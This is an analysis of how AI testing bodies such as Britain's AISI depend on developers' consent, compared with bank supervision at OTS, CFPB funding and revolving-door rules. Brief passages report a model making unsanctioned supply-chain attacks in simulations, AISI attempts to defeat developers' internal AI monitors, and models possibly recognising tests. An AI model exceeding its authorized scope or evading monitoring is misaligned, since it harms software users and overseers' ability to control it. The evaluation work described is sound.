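The public record is thinnest on training information. AISI's summaries of its 2026 tests describe what models did but include little about the data and methods used to train them. That information matters when a tester wants to know why a model misbehaved or whether it has learned to recognize a test. AISI has seen more than the models themselves in at least one respect, since in July it described attempts to defeat the internal monitoring systems that frontier developers run on their own AI.

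AISI publishes many of its findings, including some that are unfavorable to developers. On September 28 it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had described the same model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. Both can be true, since the tests differed, but AISI's report gave the public an account besides the developer's. Other AISI findings reach the public only through developers' own documentation, where the company chooses the wording. No statute protects AISI's own reports, so a British minister could stop them much as the White House stopped the US center's.

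### How consent can bend an evaluator nobody threatens

A developer can influence an evaluator without threatening it if the evaluator is worried about access to the next model. In an example with invented numbers, AISI's managers have an alarming result and must choose between a harsh report, worth 50 points to the public, and a softened one, worth 20. Testing the developer's next model is worth 200. The managers guess that the developer will withhold that model with a probability of 25 percent after a harsh report and 5 percent after a softened one. If AISI had a legal right of access, they would put the chance of losing the model at 5 percent whatever they published, because lawsuits and delay could still prevent testing.

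| Invented example | Harsh report | Softened report | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access by consent | 50 + 0.75 × 200 = 200 | 20 + 0.95 × 200 = 210 | Soften |
| Legal right of access | 50 + 0.95 × 200 = 240 | 20 + 0.95 × 200 = 210 | Publish the harsh report |

The managers soften the report whenever the added risk of losing access to the next model, multiplied by the value of testing it, exceeds the gain from publishing the harsh version. Here the added risk is 20 percentage points, which means an expected loss of 40 points against a gain of 30. They would publish the harsh version if they thought the added risk was below 15 percentage points, or if testing the next model were worth only 100 points, which would reduce the expected loss to 20. The incentive to soften is therefore strongest for the evaluators with the most valuable access, which are the most successful ones.

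The managers in this example want to serve the public and have taken into account its interest in the next test. The developer has done nothing, so the episode would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires deliberate action by the interested group. Yet the developer gets a milder report. An outsider would struggle to notice, because the softening could be a cautious adjective, a publication date some weeks after the launch, or a decision to study a different question. Private evaluators who rely on developers for access face the same trade-off.

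A report that sounds harsh may do a developer little commercial harm. Proof that a model can break into a well-defended network shows potential customers that the model is powerful as well as dangerous. A finding that a company's safeguards fail, or that its account of a model's behavior is too favorable, does more commercial harm, so it is a better test of whether an evaluator is willing to displease a developer.

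AISI's September finding on GPT-6 Astra is of this more damaging sort, but OpenAI did not cut AISI off. By December AISI had tested the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with the safeguards disabled. Anthropic's case is harder to interpret. AISI's worst findings of the summer concerned Mythos 5, and Anthropic then did not share Mythos 5.1 with AISI. But Anthropic said it had kept the model from every organization outside the United States, which White House pressure would explain better than a grudge against one tester. The published record cannot rule out that AISI softened its findings, since it omits whatever AISI chose not to report. But it suggests that the added risk, at least with OpenAI, is smaller than a nervous manager might guess.

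Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose making AISI less reliant on early access by giving it other work, such as developing shared tools and standards for Britain's growing AI testing industry and leading research on verifying what AI systems do. Early access to the next model would then matter less to AISI, so it would be less tempted to soften its findings. But an office charged with helping British testing firms grow would have a reason to overlook their faults.

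### American requests and European powers

American testing also depends on developers' consent. In August 2024 the US center signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year it tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with AISI. It made similar arrangements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, but had to delete the announcement. The president's order of June 2 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before release, but compliance is voluntary.

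However, a developer risks more by refusing in Washington than in London. A company that watched the Commerce Department act against Anthropic ten days later may find it hard to decline a polite request from the same government. That makes early access more reliable for American officials, but it also makes access a favor that an administration can use to reward or punish companies.

The European Union has put its powers into law. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, whose AI Office oversees general-purpose models, demand a developer's technical documentation and other information it needs to check compliance. For the most capable models, that documentation covers training methods and data, the kind of access for which AISI's public record is thinnest. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access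 to the model, including its source code. It may do this when the documents are insufficient to judge compliance or when it is investigating a systemic risk, but it must first consult a board of national representatives. Article 101 sets fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. The four months since then are not enough to show how the office will treat a reluctant developer. The Act also generally doesn't cover research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so the office may struggle to demand a model as early as AISI sometimes gets one by asking.

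| | AISI | US center | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements; the June 2026 order also asks for early access | Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act |
| Can demand documents | No | No | Yes |
| Can test over a developer's objection | No | No | Yes, on the Act's conditions |
| Access before release | When the developer agrees | When the developer agrees; the order seeks up to 30 days | Harder to demand |
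| Penalty for refusing | None | None in the voluntary arrangements | Fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Whether consent gets better cooperation

The British government argues that compulsory testing would reduce AISI's access to models. In December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said that if a law forced developers to accept testing, Britain might lose access to models that companies build in the United States and China. He said that having "no one to regulate" is as bad as having the companies and no regulation. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reported his remarks, which came a day after the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, suggested that developers must allow independent testing.

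AISI's record gives Reynolds some support. Developers have let it switch off their filters, attack their internal monitors and study an unreleased model. A legal order could require all of this, but it could not easily compel the informal help that makes a test good, such as an engineer explaining why a run keeps failing. Smith also cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the United Kingdom and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. She blames regulation for such delays. But the figures count releases to customers, not access for government testers, and the EU's privacy and competition laws could also hold up a launch. Britain reached 7 percent without any law on frontier AI, so the EU's stricter rules can account for only the remaining four points.

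The strongest evidence on the other side is from September, when a request from a third party interrupted AISI's access to the developers' models despite their three-year relationship and AISI's good technical reputation. A British law would not have overridden a binding American export order, but it might have helped against a request, because a company with a legal duty in Britain has a reason to refuse the White House. Narayan himself said that anyone relying on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

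The invented example also shows how much cooperation Britain could lose and still be better off with a legal right. Under consent, the managers softened their report and the public got 210 points. Under a legal right, with a harsh report, the public does better than that as long as testing the next model is worth at least 168 of the original 200 points. Access under compulsion can therefore be about 16 percent less useful before consent becomes the better option. If access is as good as before but some developers might respond by keeping models out of Britain, compulsion is still better while the chance of that is below 20 percent. Reynolds evidently thinks the real chance is higher, but he offered no estimate.

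Consent and compulsion can also work together. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other developers signed a voluntary EU code of practice that offers one way to meet the AI Act's duties, while Meta refused. The signatories cooperated even though a law stood behind the code, which suggests that compulsion doesn't necessarily drive out goodwill. But signing a code is a smaller concession than handing over a model with its filters off, so this is only modest evidence for what a compulsory test would be like.

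Reynolds's claim that no country can settle the matter alone is stronger. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement under which developers would let independent experts check how they manage risks, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. A developer could not escape a demand from the whole group by staying out of one country's market. But the United States belongs to the G20, and its government asked developers to hold their models back from AISI.

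## Bank supervisors paid by the banks they supervise

AISI gets its money from taxpayers and needs developers' consent to test their models. The US Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), by contrast, was funded by fees from the savings banks, or thrifts, that it supervised, and it had the legal power to examine them and order changes. Its examiners inspected the thrifts thoroughly, but its managers rarely ordered changes. In September 2008 the largest thrift, Washington Mutual, collapsed in the biggest bank failure in US history.

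### What the examiners found

Washington Mutual held more than $300 billion in assets and supplied 12 to 15 percent of OTS's fee revenue between 2003 and 2008. These figures come from *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), a joint review by the inspectors general of the Treasury, which housed OTS, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). OTS collected $267.3 million in fees in 2008, so the bank paid roughly $32 million to $40 million that year.

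In 2005 the bank's managers moved away from ordinary fixed-rate mortgages, partly to compete with the mortgage lender Countrywide. They estimated that subprime loans, which go to borrowers with weak credit, earned almost eight times the margin of fixed-rate ones. The bank also lent heavily through "Option ARMs," mortgages that let borrowers pay less each month than the interest they owed and added the shortfall to the debt. At the end of 2007 these made up 47 percent of the home loans on its books, and the debt was growing on 84 percent of them by value. About 73 percent of them went to borrowers who had stated their income without proving it. Fourteen employees oversaw more than 34,000 outside brokers.

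OTS put considerable effort into its examinations. Its staff spent 17,825 hours on the 2003 examination and 31,521 on the one that began in January 2007. In 2005 they warned that "the current market environment is masking potentially higher credit risk." The table lists their findings alongside two ratings. OTS's overall score, which federal bank regulators call CAMELS, runs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The FDIC's internal rating of the danger to its insurance fund runs from A to E.

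| Examination year | OTS findings | Of these, "criticisms" (the most serious) | OTS overall score | FDIC internal rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 148 | 25 | 2 | B |
| 2004 | 116 | 11 | 2 | B, then B/C |
| 2005 | 64 | 11 | 2 | B/C |
| 2006 | 45 | 3 | 2 | B/C |
| 2007 | 68 | 1 | 2 | B/C, then C |
| 2008 | 104 | 16 | 3 from February, 4 from September 18 | D, then E |

Criticisms fell from 25 to one as the bank's lending became riskier. Some of that drop may reflect real progress, since OTS judged in 2006 and 2007 that lending to borrowers with good credit had improved. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' record of a hearing on the failure, points to another cause. It includes a May 2006 Washington Mutual email saying that a colleague had got OTS "to see the light" and change its finding on home-loan underwriting to a recommendation,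 a milder category.

The inspectors general asked examiners why they had not lowered the bank's loan-quality score sooner. The examiners answered that the bank was making money and borrowers were paying, so a lower score would have been hard to defend. Under OTS's own guidance, however, profits and an absence of recent losses were not enough to justify a good score. In a September 2005 email, an OTS staff member wrote that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" a bank that had not yet lost much.

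OTS also left the bank to track its own corrections in a database the bank ran. Examiners were supposed to check the entries, but the inspectors general found signatures for certain findings on only three of the eight status reports they reviewed. They then asked OTS about 39 criticisms that still looked open. Sixteen dated from 2008 and remained unresolved when the bank failed. OTS produced some evidence of closure for another 16, half of it handwritten notes. For the last seven, it had no evidence or said that newer findings on the same subject had replaced them.

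### What enforcement followed

OTS issued a formal order against the bank in October 2007 over its anti-money-laundering controls, but never issued one over the lending that caused the bank to fail. OTS policy called for formal action when an institution broke earlier commitments to correct problems, and the inspectors general concluded that OTS should have followed that policy.

After the bank lost $1 billion in a single quarter, OTS cut the bank's score to 3 in February 2008 and asked the bank's board to pass a resolution promising improvements. The bank's regulatory relations officer drafted the resolution. Two OTS regional managers objected that it required no specific corrections, but their director approved it.

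In June OTS told the bank's chief executive that it planned a memorandum of understanding, a stronger but still informal agreement, and he pressed the agency by email to delay it. In July one OTS employee described the memorandum as "a benign supervisory document." In another email that month, between OTS and the bank, the writer conceded that anyone "looking over our shoulders" would be surprised that no memorandum existed yet. In August the bank asked OTS to drop a clause requiring an outside consultant to review the board's oversight, and OTS agreed, although its examiners had called the board weak for years. OTS signed the memorandum on September 7 and closed the bank eighteen days later, after depositors had withdrawn $16.7 billion in little more than a week.

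An automatic safeguard did not help either. US law requires regulators to restrict a bank once its capital falls below set levels, but Washington Mutual counted as well capitalized until the day it closed. The inspectors general admit that nobody can know whether earlier orders would have saved Washington Mutual, but those orders would have come before or during 2005 to 2007, when the bank made almost $618 billion in home loans.

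### How OTS held off the deposit insurer

The FDIC had more to lose than OTS. In 2008 the FDIC estimated that liquidating Washington Mutual would cost about $41.5 billion, enough to empty its insurance fund. It instead sold the bank to JPMorgan Chase at no loss to the fund.

The law let the FDIC send its own examiners into any insured bank. But under a 2002 agreement among the regulators, it first had to show the bank's main regulator that the bank was in trouble, which was hard to do without examining it. In *The Role of Regulators in Exercising Their Supervision of Washington Mutual Bank*, Rymer (2010), then the FDIC's inspector general, described to the Senate what happened when the FDIC asked to send in examiners.

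- In 2005 OTS admitted the FDIC's examiners but kept them away from Long Beach Mortgage, the bank's subprime affiliate.
- In 2006 it refused, then relented after two months. The FDIC's one permanently assigned examiner could work at the bank while OTS's team was there, and OTS would consider any others case by case.
- In 2007 it let them in but barred them from the files on home loans, although careless lending was the FDIC's main worry.
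- In 2008 it objected that nine FDIC examiners were too many and again withheld the loan files.

OTS's internal emails show that the agency read the agreement as requiring a score of 3 before the FDIC could come in. The agreement set no such condition for a bank whose position was getting worse. Because OTS set the score, keeping it at 2 also kept out the one body likely to dispute it.

The score also governed the price of deposit insurance. It kept Washington Mutual in the cheapest category until the end of 2007, and for most of that time a law prevented the FDIC from charging that category anything. When charges resumed, a credit from Congress covered most of them, so the bank paid only $51 million of the $216 million that the FDIC assessed. The FDIC gave little protection as a second overseer because its access and its prices both depended on the first supervisor's score. A second AI testing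 body would have the same weakness if it could examine a model only after the first had reported a problem.

In May 2008 the FDIC openly disputed a score for the first time. It thought the bank needed $5 billion more capital and deserved a 4, while OTS wanted to keep the score at 3. On September 8 OTS's chief operating officer was still insisting that the regional offices finish their discussions first. Seven days before the bank failed, the agencies agreed on a 4. The FDIC could have taken enforcement action on its own, but it normally had to give OTS 60 days to act and then win a vote of the FDIC's board, on which the OTS director sat.

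### How much the fees explain

The joint evaluation by the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General is strong evidence of what OTS did, because it draws on the agency's own files. It is weaker evidence of motive, since it reports the bank's share of OTS's revenue but does not blame the fees for the leniency.

Some of the record fits the stricter test that Carpenter and Moss set for capture. The bank acted on purpose, and it got a gentler finding, a weaker memorandum and more time. But the FDIC, which charged Washington Mutual nothing from 2003 to 2006, also thought a score of 2 was right until 2008. Its examiners gave the same reasons as OTS's: the loans were performing, and nobody could have foreseen how far house prices would fall. That points to a shared outlook during a boom rather than to fees. But the FDIC's private rating began to slip in mid-2004, more than three years before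 OTS changed its score. The two agencies disagreed most sharply over access and the final downgrade, where OTS had both fees and its reputation to protect.

Banks also failed without fee-funded supervision. By April 2010 Rymer's office had reviewed 58 failures among banks that the FDIC supervised. OTS did repeat its pattern, though, at IndyMac, another thrift, which it also rated 2 until shortly before the bank failed in July 2008. That failure used up 24 percent of the insurance fund. But reviews of failed banks cannot show how often OTS was equally lenient with banks that survived.

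### Why it matters that a firm can take its fees elsewhere

Countrywide's move to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 2007 is the clearest sign that a bank would leave a regulator it disliked. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013), citing the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, attributes the move to the actions of Countrywide's two previous regulators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had begun to look harder at its property appraisals, and the Federal Reserve had voiced doubts about Option ARMs. Countrywide came close to collapse the same year, and Bank of America bought it in 2008.

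Fees are portable when a firm can switch regulators and take its fees with it, as Countrywide did, and compulsory when it must pay the same regulator whatever that regulator decides. Washington Mutual's figures give a rough idea of the incentive that portable fees create. The examination that ended in September 2008 took 31,273 hours, the work of about 18 people for a year. If each cost OTS $200,000, a generous assumption, the total was $3.6 million. The bank's departure would have cost OTS $32 million to $40 million a year in fees and saved about a tenth of that in examiners' time. If a formal order raised the chance of departure by ten percentage points, issuing it would have cost OTS $3 million to $4 million a year on average. The losses from not issuing it would have fallen on the FDIC's insurance fund and the bank's shareholders.

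When fees are compulsory, a firm cannot leave for another regulator, so the regulator does not risk driving it away by issuing an order. The regulator may still worry about a firm that shrinks or fails, and the industry as a whole can lobby for lower fees. But no single firm can punish a decision by withdrawing its fees, which is why reactor owners' fees to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission pose less risk of capture than thrifts' fees to the Office of Thrift Supervision did. Proposals to pay private auditors from a common pool apply the same principle.

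Some argue that letting banks choose their regulator protects them from an arbitrary or politically driven one and encourages agencies to drop needless rules. Agarwal and colleagues present this argument alongside the objection that agencies will compete by being lax. The argument fits rules that mainly burden the bank itself better than rules that protect depositors and taxpayers, who have no say in which regulator the bank chooses.

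The effect of fees is hard to measure because the banks that pay the most are also the largest, and regulators have other reasons to treat large banks gently. In *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, Kisin and Manela (2014) used differences in the fees that bank regulators charge to separate the effect of fees from that of size, and concluded that banks paying higher fees received more lenient supervision.

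### The end of OTS

Congress abolished OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. In July 2011, supervision of its thrifts passed to the Comptroller of the Currency and the FDIC, and supervision of their parent companies passed to the Federal Reserve. The act also generally bars a bank under a formal order or a memorandum on a significant matter from changing its charter to get a new regulator, unless its current regulator does not object.

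João Granja and Christian Leuz studied the change in *The Death of a Regulator*. The law moved every OTS thrift at once, so the banks did not choose their new supervisors. Supervision of the former OTS banks became stricter. Their lending to small businesses then rose by roughly 10 percent relative to banks whose regulator stayed the same, and the increase came mainly from former OTS banks with plenty of capital. Granja and Leuz suggest that tougher supervisors forced managers to fix weaknesses in how they ran their banks. The result counts against the common objection that strict supervision reduces lending to businesses.

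The study does not isolate the effect of fees. The Comptroller of the Currency is also funded by fees from the banks it supervises, and the thrifts that moved there from the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) got new examiners, managers and practices at the same time. The study does show that the identity of the supervisor mattered, which fits the view that OTS had been unusually lenient.

### Two supervisors taking turns

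Bank supervisors are usually hard to compare fairly because banks can choose among them. If banks overseen by one agency fail more often, the agency may be lax, or weak banks may seek it out. Agarwal and colleagues found a group of banks that could not make this choice.

American banks with a state charter have one state and one federal supervisor. The federal supervisor is the Federal Reserve for banks that belong to its system and the FDIC for the rest. Both supervisors used to examine each bank. In 1994 Congress passed the Riegle Act to cut paperwork, and the two began to take turns examining banks on a fixed schedule, every 12 months or every 18 for smaller banks. Both apply the same rules and the same 1-to-5 rating scale.

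The schedule determines whether a state or federal examination comes next, regardless of the bank's condition. If federal examiners repeatedly give the same bank worse scores, the examiners must be the reason. The researchers subtracted each bank's average score and the average for each quarter, then compared what remained under the two supervisors. They used examinations from 1996 to 2010, and only of banks whose last score was 1 or 2, because weaker banks leave the rotation.

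Federal examiners were much tougher than state examiners and made 62 percent of the downgrades. The gap was widest between the Federal Reserve and the states, with the Federal Reserve making 73 percent of the downgrades. For downgrades to a score of 3 or worse, the federal share across all banks was 69 percent. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, so scores tended to worsen after a federal visit and recover after a state one. The difference was largest for the quality of management, the part of the score that leaves examiners the most discretion.

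These may be underestimates, because some banks began to adjust their books in the two quarters before a federal examination was due, which would have made federal scores milder. In the quarters after a federal examination, banks held more capital, admitted to more bad loans and reported lower profits, but their lending growth did not slow.

A tougher score is not necessarily a better one, so Agarwal and colleagues also looked at which banks later got into trouble. The gap between federal and state scores was wider in states where more banks failed and in states where banks repaid less of their bailout money after the 2008 crisis. For individual banks, a one-standard-deviation increase in the past gap raised the likelihood of later severe distress by 40 percent, even after allowing for the bank's past scores. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of scores because lenient regulators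 were not assigned to states at random. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the ideal number of troubled banks is above zero if banks are to take useful risks.

The study also does not recommend replacing constant oversight by the tougher agency with alternating supervision. Before alternation began, both supervisors examined each bank in every cycle; afterward, they took turns. Compared with similar national banks and thrifts, the banks' scores then improved, their capital fell slightly and they reported fewer bad loans. Alternation saved money but made supervision more lenient. It also gave researchers a separate assessment of the same bank from each agency, which joint examinations had not.

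The Riegle Act rotates agencies, so these results provide little evidence about rotating individual inspectors among firms, which is meant to stop them from growing too close to one company. AI testing has no equivalent rotation schedule, so a difference between two testers' findings could come from the testers or from the access each received.

### Why state examiners were softer

Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations and found the most support for concern about the local economy. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between its examiners' scores and those of federal examiners widened by around 50 percent. State officials may have feared that a harsh score would cost local jobs and loans. If so, the banks' interests shaped supervision without any bank having to ask, at a time when problems were most likely.

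A shortage of skill also mattered. States that spent more of their budgets on training, or employed more experienced examiners, gave banks scores closer to those of the federal agencies. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference. This suggests that experience and training may matter more than headcount for an AI testing office, though examining a small bank's loans is far more routine than probing a new model.

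The third explanation was capture. Official corruption in a state, measured by convictions and other indices, did not predict leniency. To test for revolving doors, the researchers used the online résumés of former state examiners to calculate what share had gone on to jobs in finance. States where the share was higher were tougher on banks, the opposite of what would be expected if examiners were going easy on banks to win such jobs. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the job market rewarded skill and that revolving doors do not explain the states' leniency.

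That conclusion has limits. The paper uses the same measure to gauge examiners' quality, so a larger effect of skill could hide a small revolving-door effect. The measure counts moves to the financial sector as a whole, so it cannot show whether an examiner was soft on the particular bank that later hired them. It also covers only examiners, while a firm hoping for a favor might care more about the officials who approve enforcement, such as the director who accepted Washington Mutual's own draft.

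Fees may also have played a part. State supervisors charge fees that rise with a bank's assets, whereas the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge nothing for examinations. The gap between state and federal scores was about 30 percent wider for each standard deviation increase in a bank's size. Fees could explain that pattern, but so could the greater number of jobs at large banks or the difficulty of understanding them.

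### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and money from politicians

When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in the Dodd-Frank Act, it tried to free the bureau from both industry fees and yearly budget votes. Each quarter, the bureau's director asks the Federal Reserve for what the bureau reasonably needs, up to a cap that the act set at 12 percent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

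The industry attacked this arrangement first, when a trade association of payday lenders argued that it violated the Constitution's rule that money may leave the Treasury only through an appropriation made by law. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the claim 7–2 in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation needs only a law that identifies a source of public money and authorizes spending it for stated purposes. Congress can therefore lawfully give an oversight body, including one for AI, a standing source of money.

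The next threat came from the bureau's own leadership. In 2020 the Supreme Court had struck down the director's protection from dismissal. President Trump dismissed the director in February 2025, and Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became acting head. Vought told staff to stop most work and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment because it already held about $710 million. In April the bureau tried to dismiss roughly 1,500 of its 1,700 or so employees, which led to a long court case. In July Congress cut the bureau's funding cap from 12 percent to 6.5 percent, which showed that a new majority could reduce even funding set outside the yearly budget.

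In November 2025 the administration went further and argued that the bureau could not lawfully draw any money. Under the act, the funds come from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings." The administration read this to mean profits, and the Fed had been running losses since 2022. On December 30 federal judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected that reading, and in January 2026 Vought asked the Fed for another payment.

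The bureau's design kept Congress from cutting off its funding by refusing to appropriate money, but a director could still cut it off by not requesting any. A law requiring the Federal Reserve to transfer a minimum sum every quarter without a request would have prevented this. An acting head could still have left the money unspent, so a guaranteed budget does little to protect an agency whose leader the president can replace at will.

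## Cooling-off rules for officials who leave to join industry

Even an agency with a secure budget employs people who may hope to work for the companies it oversees. Legislatures pass cooling-off rules to keep that hope from affecting official decisions and to keep former officials from selling their contacts. The main American rule limits whom former officials may contact, but not which jobs they may take.

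### What US law forbids

For one year after leaving, a senior U.S. official may not contact their old agency on someone else's behalf to influence an official decision (18 U.S.C. 207(c)). The ban covers every subject, including matters that arose after the official left. It applies mainly to people whose basic pay was at least 86.5 percent of level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top appointees. In 2021 that threshold was $172,400.

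Other parts of the law apply at any salary. Former officials may never represent anyone before the government on a specific case in which they took a substantial personal part. For two years, they also may not represent anyone on cases that were pending under their responsibility in their last year in government. Cabinet secretaries face a broader version of the bar on senior officials, which lasts two years and covers contact with top appointees in every department.

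Kalmenovitz and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who leaves the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for a law firm. If she was senior, she is barred for a year from arguing a case against the commission, writing to its staff or meeting with them. But she may advise colleagues who do these things and lobby Congress or other agencies about the commission's work. Likewise, a senior official who left the US center for an AI developer could not contact the center for a year, but could still contact the Treasury or the White House, where the important decisions about Anthropic's models were made in June 2026.

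The Office of Government Ethics can waive the one-year bar for positions that an agency would otherwise struggle to fill, as long as the waiver would not allow undue influence. The SEC had such a waiver for about ten years, which researchers later used as a test case.

### Salaries just below the threshold

Most research on the revolving door starts with officials who have already left. If an official was gentle with a firm and later joined it, the official may have been seeking the job, or the firm may have liked someone who already shared its views. Kalmenovitz and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by studying people still in office. An official who wants to lobby later has a reason to stay below the salary threshold, because earning one dollar above it triggers the cooling-off rule.

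They used freedom of information requests to collect about 22 million payroll records from 2004 to 2021, each covering one federal employee in one year. For each of 166 agencies, they counted employees in $1,000 salary bands. They then fitted a smooth curve to the counts, excluding salaries near the threshold, to estimate how many people would have earned each salary without the threshold. They also accounted for the crowding at the top of each pay grade, where people wait for promotion.

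At 33 agencies, including the SEC, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, more people than the curve predicted had salaries just below the threshold, and fewer had salaries just above it. The other 133, including the Environmental Protection Agency, had no clear cluster. When the researchers repeated the analysis around a false threshold $20,000 lower, they found clusters at only two agencies.

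The SEC provided the best check. Its waiver from the rule began in 2003 and ended in April 2014, at the commission's request. SEC salaries did not cluster below the threshold from 2003 to 2013, but they clearly did from 2014 to 2021. A shortage of senior posts could explain clustering, but not why it began when the rule started to apply.

The officials in the cluster had received nearly 30 percent more promotions than colleagues in a similar pay range, and their bonuses were 22 percent larger, so they were not poor performers who had stopped rising. But their promotions and raises slowed as they approached the threshold. Those who left government were more than twice as likely as the average leaver to become lobbyists, though only 0.19 percent of all leavers did.

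Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that officials at the 33 agencies would give up as much as about $6,400 a year to stay below the salary threshold. That is 7.4 percent of the average salary at those agencies, but less than 4 percent of a salary near the 2021 threshold. Their estimate that 49 percent of staff respond to the incentive describes officials who had a real choice about crossing the threshold, because the formula measures the share of people missing from a narrow band just above it. Only 4.3 percent of employees at these agencies ever earned a salary within $5,000 below the threshold.

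These results come from the latest version of the paper, from October 2023, and some differ greatly from earlier versions. The table compares them with a summary of the findings Kalmenovitz and colleagues presented in April 2023 and with their July draft.

| Estimate | April 2023 | July 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies with a cluster | 13 | 35 | 33 |
| Share of staff who respond | 32% | 31% | 49% |
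| Yearly pay given up | $4,000 | $11,000 | $6,400 |
| Shortfall in regulations compared with other agencies | 51% | 51% | 15% |
| Predicted rise in leniency if Congress ended the bar | Almost 3% | 1.3% | 1.7% |

The direction of the results stayed the same in every version, so the existence of a cluster is much better established than its size.

### Whether these officials regulate more gently

Officials who protect a future job are not necessarily lenient with industry, so Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared the paperwork rules of the 33 agencies with those of the others. The 33 agencies had 8.9 fewer rules each (the average agency had 60), and their rules required 2.1 million fewer hours of work a month.

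The main caveat, which Kalmenovitz and colleagues state in the July draft, is that "bunching is not randomly assigned across agencies." The threshold shows that some officials value outside jobs, but whatever makes an agency's staff value them could also lead it to write fewer rules. Financial and environmental regulators, for example, differ in many ways besides their employees' ambitions. Fewer rules also don't necessarily harm the public, and the researchers take no position on whether the lighter burden is good or bad. The comparison therefore falls well short of the proof of capture that Carpenter and Moss require.

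Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied 609 SEC enforcement lawyers whose salaries between 2010 and 2017 were within $5,000 of the threshold for the one-year contact ban. Before the ban applied, lawyers just above and just below the threshold brought similar numbers of cases. Afterwards, those above it led more cases, alleged fraud more often and filed more contested suits than those below it. The researchers conclude that officials are tougher when an outside job is worth less to them.

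But lawyers could partly choose which side of the threshold they were on. The share just below it rose from 64 percent before the change to 94 percent after. The few who stayed above it may have cared least about leaving, and they may always have been tougher enforcers. In that case the bar would have sorted lawyers without making anyone tougher.

### What a longer ban would achieve

Kalmenovitz and colleagues built a model of an official who chooses whether to stay below the threshold. In its simplest form, the largest share of salary that an official would give up is:

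g = λθτ / (r − μ)

Here λ is the yearly chance of leaving for a private job, θ is the appeal of private pay relative to government pay, τ is the share of future private earnings lost to the ban, r is the rate at which people discount future income, and μ is yearly pay growth.

As a rough example using government-wide averages, about 9.7 percent of employees leave each year and pay grows by 4.1 percent a year. The researchers assume a discount rate of 10 percent. Someone who joins at 23, leaves after 15 years and retires at 65 has 27 working years left after leaving, so a one-year ban costs 1/27 of later earnings, which makes τ 3.7 percent. If a private job appeals as much as the current one, θ is 1, and g is 0.097 × 0.037 / 0.059, or about 6 percent of salary. A two-year ban would double both τ and g.

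This is why a longer ban does little in the full model. Officials would accept almost twice the pay cut to escape a two-year ban, but leniency toward industry would fall by only 0.5 percent and the number of people willing to work for the government by 0.13 percent. Abolishing the ban would raise leniency by 1.7 percent and recruitment by about 0.2 percent.

Better monitoring appears far more effective. In a summary for ProMarket, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao describe a scenario in which lenient regulators are twice as likely to be caught and reprimanded. Leniency falls by 50 percent, and recruitment falls by 4.1 percent. However, the 50 percent figure follows mostly from the model's assumptions. The researchers assume that the harm to an official from being lenient rises with the square of the leniency, so doubling that harm halves the leniency the official chooses. The result is a reason to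 take monitoring seriously, but it doesn't measure how much monitoring would reduce leniency in practice.

Congress's rules for its own staff use a similar pay threshold. According to PoliSciData, a political science site, Elisa Wirsching (2025) found that congressional staff took lower-paid positions to avoid their ban. Cain and Drutman (2014), cited by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, found that a one-year ban introduced in 2007 reduced the share of covered staff who became lobbyists but raised demand for staff it did not cover. A rule based on duties rather than salary would be harder to avoid, because an official cannot as easily give up the power to approve a report while keeping the job.

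### State utility commissions

The strongest test of whether cooling-off laws change regulators' decisions uses electricity prices. State utility commissioners set the rates power companies may charge, so a commissioner who wants a job with one might allow higher prices. If cooling-off laws weaken that temptation, prices should fall after a state passes one.

States adopted these laws in different years, so *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) compares changes in electricity prices in states that had just passed a law with changes in states that had not, using data from 1960 to 1996. Most of the laws covered large parts of the state workforce and did not mention utility commissioners, so legislatures probably did not pass them in response to electricity prices. Law and Long also found that neither prices nor the state's politics predicted when a law would pass.

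The laws had no detectable effect on the prices that households and commercial customers paid. Industrial customers paid between 5 and 9 percent less in the first four years. After that, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, although prices were still an estimated 5 percent lower from the sixth year onward. The early effect may be smaller than it seems, because industrial prices in these states were already an estimated 4 percent lower in the year before the law, though that estimate could be due to chance. Measured from that year, the largest drop was about five percentage points.

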